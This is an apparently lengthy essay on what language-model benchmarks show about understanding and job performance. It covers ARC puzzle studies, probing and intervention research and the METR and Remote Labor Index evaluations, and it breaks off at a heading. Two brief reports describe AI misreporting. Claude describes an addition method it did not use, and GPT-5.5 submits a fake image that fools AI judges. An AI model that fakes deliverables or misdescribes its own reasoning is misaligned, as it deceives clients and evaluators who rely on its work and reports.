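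The team also had models check their own work. In one test, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged which it was, contradicting itself 11% of the time on average. In the other, a model wrote new questions related to MMLU questions it had answered correctly, then answered them and marked its answers. About 31% of the marks differed from the expected mark. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, since a model may also approve its own mistakes. It is better described as a lower bound on errors, because it includes slips in marking as well as misunderstandings.

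The two checks also rank the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most in the first check but were among the better models in the second. Across the nine models tested, the two sets of scores correlate at about −0.5, whereas two measures of the same fault should correlate positively.

### Five uses of one rule

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied this design to newer models and ARC puzzles. For each of 400 puzzles from the first version of ARC, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge five pairs of grids, make a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The model did each task in a new conversation.

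| Model | Usual ARC test | All five uses | Expected if the five results were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

Much of the drop comes from requiring five passes instead of one. A model that passes each of five tests 84% of the time would pass all five only 42% of the time if the results were unrelated. Every model did better than its five scores would predict on that assumption, so success at one use of a rule tends to go with success at the others, though this could also be because some puzzles are easier than others. Kimi came last on the usual test but roughly equalled Claude on all five uses, so the wider test measures something the usual one doesn't. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all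 five uses more than 8% of the time. The team had checked that someone could solve each of these puzzles, but didn't measure how often people would pass all five uses.

Beger and colleagues conclude that models "frequently contradict" rules they have stated correctly. They base this on cases where a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer elsewhere, in which the program's output matched the answer only 21% of the time. But this figure would be low anyway, because a correct program should hardly ever produce a wrong answer. Some did because the team counted a program as correct if it passed the puzzle's own examples, and such a program can still fail on other grids.

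The error rate when a model's program was correct is more informative. According to the published counts, GPT-5.4 got 3% of its judgements about pairs of grids wrong in these cases, Gemini 5%, Claude 7% and MiniMax 17%. When the models had to make a new pair, the error rates ranged from 7% to 22%. The strongest models usually acted in line with the rule they had written, even in a separate conversation and at low reasoning effort.

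### Right answers and the rules behind them

ConceptARC is a set of 480 simpler puzzles, each about one of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to produce the grid and state the rule in words. They then sorted the rules by whether they used the intended concept, fitted the examples in some other way, or didn't fit the examples.

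In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the numbers are only labels for the colours. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a colour by how often each number appeared and got the right grid.

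OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when it received them as numbers and could run code, slightly more than people's 73%. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Accuracy therefore overstates how often o3 found the intended abstraction.

When o3 received pictures instead, it solved 29.2% of the tasks but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini solved 5.8% and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could identify the rule and still draw the wrong answer. Accuracy here understates how often they found the rule.

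The comparison with people is weaker than it appears from these numbers. People saw the grids as pictures, and might also have used the numbers that stand for colours if they had been shown those instead. Another 19% of the rules behind their correct grids were too unclear to classify. If all of these were unintended, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be well below 20 points. People also make mistakes with concepts they have. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports 91% accuracy on ConceptARC for people and 25% for GPT-4, whereas the 73% counts only people's first attempts.

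A model's stated rule might not be how it solved the puzzle, although the rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues examined. They also ran 48 puzzles three times, and each model's rules fell into the same category all three times on only about 55% of the puzzles. A model may use the intended concept on one attempt and a shortcut on the next, so asking whether it "has" the concept can be too simple.

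### Languages with no examples

Zimmerman and colleagues' invented languages also block familiar shortcuts, because no existing text follows the languages' rules. The team tested five models: GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning.

Two of the prompts listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. One asked for an ordinary English story, and the other asked for a story in a language made of those pairs. A model that only echoed its prompt would use the pairs equally often in both stories. In GPT-4o's typical story, the pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs after the request for English and 57% after the request for the new language. Llama's two sets of stories were too similar to tell apart reliably.

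Other rules required an extra, irrelevant verb beside each verb. When the prompt stressed that the verbs should be unrelated in meaning, all five models chose less similar pairs. The hardest rule required a translation into digits and punctuation, with about 17 constraints and no characters in common with the prompt. On a scale where 1 means identical to the answer key, Qwen3 with reasoning typically scored 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

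These older models succeeded unevenly, but one clear success is enough to refute the strong stochastic-parrot claim that no model can go beyond surface patterns. Zimmerman and colleagues present their results as an existence proof and do not infer human-like understanding from them. They also point out that one can't tell from a model's output whether the model failed to represent a rule or had trouble producing such unusual text. The models did worse as the required text became less familiar, as *Embers of Autoregression* would predict.

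### Lacking a concept or applying it unreliably

A person who adds two long columns of figures and gets one wrong still knows how to add. Similarly, only some of the failures above are good evidence that a model lacks competence, rather than that it performed poorly on one occasion. BERT's errors on HANS are the clearest evidence of missing competence, because almost all of them occurred where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. In contrast, o1-preview's cipher errors look more like unreliability.

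In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on ConceptARC's concepts, each with ten test grids. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Even a solver that gets each grid right 95% of the time would solve all ten only about 60% of the time. Still, in about 70% of the puzzles, the model solved some grids and failed others. It could have had the right rule and made mistakes applying it, or had a rule that works only on some grids.

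A partial rule is likely when a model has few examples to learn from. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on three examples per puzzle, and it completed all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles, compared with 58% when it had 24 examples per puzzle. They also found that Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations of two puzzles tended to be more alike if both involved the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects. Sharing a concept such as "inside and outside" mattered less. This suggests the model forms some abstractions, though not always the ones the puzzles' designers had in mind. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

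For newer models, repeated testing suggests that failures come mostly from unreliability. In the *PotARCin* study, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had already passed all five uses. Trying each of the five uses once exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, while trying a single use five times exposed one 20.2% of the time. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared without changing the use. However, selecting puzzles the model had already passed excluded most of those where it lacked the rule.

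The distinction matters because repetition can correct slips. Suppose a model gets 60% of grids right. If its errors are independent slips, taking the majority answer from 15 attempts raises its accuracy to at least 79%, but if they come from a fixed wrong rule, accuracy stays at 60%.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by asking a model to state the rule of a new puzzle and then apply it to 20 grids in the same conversation. On half of the grids, the intended rule and the most likely shortcut should give different answers. The researchers would repeat the test in many new conversations.

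| Explanation | Within one conversation | Across conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on a shortcut | It fails where the shortcut gives the wrong grid | The same grids fail again |
| It has the rule but slips | Errors are scattered | Different grids fail |
| It infers a different rule each time | Errors fit one wrong rule | The rule and the errors change |

In some conversations, the researchers would supply the correct rule in words. If the errors disappeared, the model's difficulty was in finding the rule, and if they remained, the difficulty was in applying it.

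People would need to take the same test, with some seeing numbers and others pictures. We can't tell from the ConceptARC data how often people state the right rule and then fail to follow it, because nobody recorded the rules behind their wrong grids. If a model's errors followed the same few patterns as people's, we could learn as much about the model from a short exam as we do about a person.

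## Whether models represent the world that text describes

Two programs can get full marks on a test of two-digit addition, one by adding and the other by looking up each sum in a stored table. More questions of the same kind would never distinguish them, but reading their code would. Researchers can also look inside language models, though far less easily. Their findings bear on the validity of benchmarks, because on Borsboom's account a test is valid only if differences in an ability cause the differences in scores. The findings also bear on Sutskever's claim that good prediction requires understanding whatever produced the text.

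In this debate, a language model has a world model if it internally represents the things and processes that text describes and uses that representation to produce its output. To show this, researchers need evidence both that the representation exists and that the model uses it.

### Probing and intervention

A language model turns its input into next-token probabilities in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. To probe a model, researchers record its activations on many inputs and train a much smaller program, the probe, to predict some quantity from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes weighted sums of the activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the quantity.

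The model may not use the information a probe finds. A listener can judge a car's speed from its engine noise, but muffling the engine wouldn't slow the car. A powerful probe might also compute much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model, so researchers often run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the model runs and watch the output. If the model uses the representation, its output should change to match. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers sometimes treat a successful probe as evidence that a representation controls the output, when only an intervention can provide that evidence.

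### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs on the board, which a list of moves doesn't include.

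Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only the names of squares, such as A4, and learned to predict the next one. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team left every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data.

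The team then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe, a small neural network, misclassified about 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified about 26%. Linear probes had error rates above 20%.

In the intervention, Li and colleagues adjusted the model's activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position before the intervention and 0.12 after it. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it also displaces a right one, so the model must have produced exactly the right set of moves in at least 94% of positions. It did slightly better on boards that no legal game could produce, where no game in its training data could have supplied the answer.

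Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, which is why earlier linear probes had failed. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, against 75% for black, white and empty. The team could change a disc's owner simply by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, and this left 0.10 errors per position. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

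These results count against the idea that a system trained only on form can learn nothing about what the form describes. Bender and Koller could reply that the moves in Othello completely determine the board, whereas text leaves out much of the world. The researchers also trained most of these probes on actual board positions, so the link between activations and particular squares came from the researchers.

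### Many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, tentatively concludes that the model works out the board using many independent rules and has no compact procedure for the whole board. Under one rule, roughly, if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, the model treats B4, C4 and D4 as more likely to be the opponent's. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers then correct the mistake. Many individual neurons, the network's basic units, respond to patterns of discs that make one particular move legal. Others respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early in a game.

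One reader replied that a compiled program for checking legal moves is also a long series of local checks, which would look just as unrelated if a computer ran them all at once. Another pointed out that the obvious method updates the board up to 60 times in a row, which a network with eight layers can't do.

A board assembled from hundreds of local rules can still guide the choice of moves, so local rules don't undermine the intervention results. But they do make the model less likely to handle every unusual position correctly. The model also has another route to an answer. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Altering the internal board still changed the model's moves in late positions, so it seems to use both routes at once.

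### Good directions from an incoherent map

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four, played until a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, though it represents nothing about the board.

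Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole sequences of moves. Their compression score measures whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. Their distinction scores measure whether it correctly distinguishes the continuations allowed after sequences that lead to different situations.

They applied these measures to models trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and one from random routes. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. In the detour test, each of a model's choices had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn.

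| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location read by a probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The first two models gave excellent directions but did not reroute reliably when something unexpected happened. Probes still did well at recovering a journey's current location from the models' activations, so that information was present even though it did not make rerouting reliable.

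Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes. The best-known map, from the model trained on random routes, contains streets that run in impossible directions and pass over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain these streets, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

Yet this model handled nearly all detours, even when they replaced half its turns. A model can evidently give robust directions even if its map is incoherent. The compression score is also strict. A pair of routes scores zero if the model allows even one continuation after the first route that it doesn't allow after the second. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each turn in it a probability above 1%, so a small difference in probabilities can count as a complete failure.

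Training data made a large difference in Othello too. A model trained on random games did well on both kinds of score, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as it faced unexpected moves. Expert games and shortest routes contain few examples of recovering from a bad move. The design of the network also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports substantial gains on the taxi task from using more layers.

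General-purpose language models showed similar inconsistencies in 2024. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed the arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21 because it often accepted a new clue after one set of statements and rejected it after an equivalent set. Current models may not do this, but a perfect score on the puzzles would not rule it out.

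### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A model could also represent the world well enough for its original task but be unable to apply that representation to a new one. Kepler could predict where a planet would go from the shape of its orbit, while Newton's laws also explained the forces involved and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of knowledge a model acquires from orbits. They trained a 109-million-parameter network on planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of position had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

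Their inductive bias probe tests how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task. The team made 100 small datasets in which the answers depended on the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses, then trained a separate copy of the model on each. If the model organised orbits by these quantities, the copies should give similar answers for planets in similar states. They often didn't, and they often gave similar answers for planets in very different states.

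The team also trained the model to predict gravitational force, then used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions. Under Newton's law, force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples, including one in which force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. Such a program returns the best formula it can find for any data, so the model may never have calculated a cosine, but the results do show that its predictions did not follow a single law.

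One objection is that a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so a model could not learn the mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues addressed this by training another model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion, and got nearly identical results.

The same probe complicates the findings on Othello. By its measures, a transformer (the type of network behind GPT models) trained on Othello was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to report the board, the boards it got wrong often allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. This fits Dalla Riva's analysis, in which a predictor gains little from separating states that lead to the same next tokens. The probe's results don't contradict the intervention results, because a network may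 use an internal representation of the board to choose moves but not to learn other tasks. Further training also changes the network, so a poor result may partly reflect how that training was done.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed the failure on orbits partly to how positions were encoded for the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training, tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than tokens for distant ones. After training, the model's internal map was still so distorted that a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud.

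Liu and colleagues instead supplied positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the model more stable. They then varied how many past positions it could use. The table shows how accurately linear probes could read two kinds of quantity.

| Past positions available | Shape of the orbit (R²) | Gravitational force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

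The network given a long history of positions seemed to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, while the one given only two positions seemed to calculate forces. This evidence comes only from probes, so it doesn't establish that either network used these quantities. The network with the longer history predicted better, so if the probes are right, training for accurate prediction can favour a description of the orbit over the law behind it. That weakens Sutskever's argument that predicting well means understanding the underlying reality.

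### Planning, shared concepts and addition in Claude

Board games and orbits have a known structure that researchers can look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Because single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, the team built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced how features influenced one another, then tested their hypotheses by intervening on the original model.

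Claude answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. A memorised link directly from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the original answer.

In a poetry experiment, the team gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the team inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. A model that produces one token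 at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens ahead. However, the team found such features in only about half the poems it examined.

Claude also used many of the same features when asked in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small". Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt made it give a synonym in each language. This is good evidence of a concept that doesn't depend on particular words, though English remained the privileged default for output.

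To add 36 and 59, Claude used one set of features to estimate that the total was near 92 and another to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A model can therefore describe a correct method that it did not use, which is a reason for caution about studies that judge understanding by the rules models state.

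The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active both in sums written with a plus sign and when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When the team substituted a feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even for those prompts it captures only a small part of what the model does.

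### Whether other models plan their rhymes

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same planning in three families of models that anyone can download: Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In all three, a linear probe could read information about the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when Ma and Rui swapped activations between prompts, they found that only the largest Gemma model relied on the information stored at the line break. The others kept using the last word of the first line. Probes alone would have suggested that all the models planned at the line break.

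*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that changing rhyme features at the end of the first line changes the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Unlike Claude, these models showed little sign of choosing the intervening words to prepare for the new rhyme. But *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that the line break had no effect on the rhyme in any model it tested, all far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

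The studies may disagree partly because they count different things as planning. A model that looks back at "grab it" when it needs a rhyme has tracked a constraint, but it hasn't chosen "rabbit" in advance. The strongest evidence for planning would be that changing the intended word also changes the words before it. So far, that evidence is clearest for Claude, and studies of other models disagree on how widespread such planning is.

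### When internal structure counts as understanding

Interventions can show that a model uses a representation, but deciding whether that counts as understanding still requires a theory of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such findings, combined with such a theory, make it increasingly hard to maintain that models merely imitate patterns. They propose several tiers of understanding and emphasise unification, in which an internal structure brings different cases together. Claude's concept of smallness does this across languages, and its addition feature does it across sums and citations. The orbit model lacked this unity when it gave a different law of force for each sample.

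Beckmann and Queloz also hold that models differ from people in using many different mechanisms in parallel. Claude's two routes to 95 fit that description, as do the two routes to a legal move in Othello. People also mix memorised facts, estimates and rules, so using several methods can't by itself rule out understanding. Someone who thinks understanding requires a single compact principle will still see it as a failure. Findings about features also won't persuade someone who thinks that words mean nothing without an intention to communicate, unless researchers agree on what such an intention would look like inside a model.

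Freiesleben objects that findings like these are still too narrow to explain a broad ability such as reasoning. A follower of Borsboom might respond that the ability is the behaviour itself. Freiesleben answers that this gives up the causal account, because a model's behaviour on one test doesn't cause its behaviour on another.

His objection correctly identifies a limit of present evidence. Knowing how Claude adds 36 and 59 doesn't explain its score on a mathematics benchmark, and it explains even less about why another model scores higher. But broad abilities may still have internal causes. A broad ability might consist of many narrow mechanisms that work together, and researchers would then have to show how these mechanisms combine instead of looking for a single "reasoning" component.

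A convincing test would start with a narrower ability, such as keeping track of where things are. Researchers would find the mechanism a model uses for this in one kind of problem, say stories about objects moved between boxes. Before disabling the mechanism, they would publish one list of other tests that should depend on it, such as following a chess game or the variables in a program, and another of tests that shouldn't, such as vocabulary. Disabling it should lower scores on the first list and hardly change them on the second. Disabling an equal number of randomly chosen features should not have the same effect.

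Researchers would also change a single represented fact, such as which box holds the key, and check that all the model's later answers about the key changed consistently. To connect this with benchmark scores, they would repeat the work on many models and test whether differences in the mechanism explain differences in scores. They would also test whether strengthening the mechanism in a weak model raises that model's scores on the tests it is predicted to affect. If so, they would have found the kind of cause that Borsboom's followers ask for. If the mechanism mattered only for stories about boxes, a high score on those stories would be weak evidence of any other ability.

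## Whether scores predict performance outside the test

People who buy or regulate language models mostly want to know how well a model will do a job. A test score could predict that even if nobody knew how the model worked internally.

### Why a test and a job can diverge

Most benchmark questions require one answer, whereas a job takes many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single failure ruins the work, a job with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step job succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. That four-point gain on a test of single steps would more than double the number of jobs completed successfully.

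This assumes nobody corrects mistakes. The last column below is for a worker who notices every failed step and retries it once, with the same chance of success.

| Success per step | 20-step job, no corrections | 20-step job, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 44% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

A worker who gets 90% of steps right and spots every error can finish as many jobs as one who gets 99% right and spots none. Errors are often easy to spot in programming and mathematics, because the code crashes or a proof checker rejects a line, but a mistake in a floor plan may go unnoticed until the client complains. A test made of separate questions does little to measure how well a model finds its own mistakes.

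Jobs also involve goals that nobody has fully stated. A client may ask for a livelier logo but be unable to say what would make it livelier. Software projects have conventions that experienced members follow without writing them down. A program that marks answers can apply only the standards its makers thought to include, so a benchmark may leave out much of what makes work acceptable.

### Experienced programmers with and without AI

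METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial to measure how AI tools affect real programming work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

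The developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then each task was randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they defined the tasks before the random assignment, they couldn't make AI look more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

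Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

At the time, leading models could complete 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without help. Those scores are consistent with the slowdown. Suppose a task takes an expert 60 minutes alone, and that prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its attempt takes 30 minutes. If the attempt is usable 40% of the time and the expert otherwise starts again, the average is 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 66 minutes, which is 10% slower than working alone. If it is usable 70% of the time, the average falls to 48 minutes, which is 20% faster. So a tool that can do nearly half the tasks may still slow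 an expert down until its success rate passes a threshold. In the trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

The threshold was probably high for these developers because they knew their code well. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best, and Becker and colleagues say the results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial's most general lesson may be that self-reports are unreliable, since the developers thought AI had sped up their work when it had slowed it down.

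METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. Both estimates are probably too low, because 30 to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One didn't submit tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people willing to do half their work without AI. METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the effect had grown.

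Developers who work faster with AI don't necessarily make their team faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. It reports that by May 2026 individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The data are observational, so AI may not have caused all of that growth. But a benchmark that stops when the code passes its tests would not measure any of these increases.

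### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

METR (2026) asked four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, to review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified. The changes covered 95 tasks in three projects and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

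The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below benchmark scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the automated tests.

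Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others passed the tests but broke other code or failed to fix the problem. SWE-bench Verified underrepresents the ability to fix software because it measures only the part that its tests can check.

Test scores and maintainer acceptance also rose at different times. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, so the benchmark overstated its improvement. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed on 63, which understated its improvement because the main gain was in code quality. Over the whole period, acceptance seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level and depended on which models METR included.

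The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the work. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. Because of the gap, it would be wrong to conclude from a score of 60% that a model can resolve 60% of a project's issues.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 whole projects instead of single tasks. Most were bought from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. The projects include work in architecture, product design, video games, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

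An AI agent receives the client's brief and the input files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5, which had scored full marks in mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, had a rate of 1.7%. Reviewers found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, and another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data visualisation.

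Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The last column shows the success rate per step that would give the same overall rate on a hypothetical 20-step job without corrections.

| Best reported system | Automation rate | Equivalent success per step |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 83% |
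| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 16.1% | 91% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 96% |

Real projects don't all have 20 steps, but the calculation shows how steady improvement can look like failure followed by a sudden breakthrough. When models got 83% of steps right, their exam scores already looked impressive, but almost none of their projects were acceptable. Raising the share of correct steps by 13 percentage points, to 96%, multiplied the automation rate by more than 16.

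Better harnesses also contributed. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, describes a new set-up in which a second agent checks the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for correction. This resembles the retry column in the earlier table. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. The difference between the early and late scores therefore doesn't come from better models alone, though customers benefit from a better harness too.

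The lag in 2025 shows that nobody could infer a model's level at freelance work from its exam scores, though the later rise suggests that the two were related. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scores 150, GPT-6 Astra 169 and Fable 5.2 174. Anthropic's table gives Astra an automation rate of about 21%. An S-shaped curve of the kind Epoch AI uses, drawn through the results for GPT-5 and Astra, predicts about 35% for a model at 174, not far from Fable 5.2's 41.3%. Results from three models in different harnesses can't establish a rule, but they fit the idea that general scores can forecast performance on a job once someone has measured the job's difficulty on the same scale.

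Without that measurement, the index could mislead. Astra and Fable 5.2 are only five points apart, compared with 19 for GPT-5 and Astra, but the automation rate doubles from Astra to Fable 5.2. The same five points may make no difference for easier work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, although Opus 5.5 also completed only about 21% of the freelance projects.

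The Remote Labor Index is itself a test, so it leaves out some kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see the result, such as improving a website's search ranking. They kept 230 of the projects private, which makes leaked answers unlikely, but developers can still train on similar projects.

The human judges also need to be checked again. In the original study they agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. At an automation rate near 40%, it matters much more whether judges agree on which projects to accept. AI judges cannot yet replace them. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the company Scale AI, tested AI judges in July. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's score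 nearly threefold. GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake image of one 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model.

### Problems with no answer key

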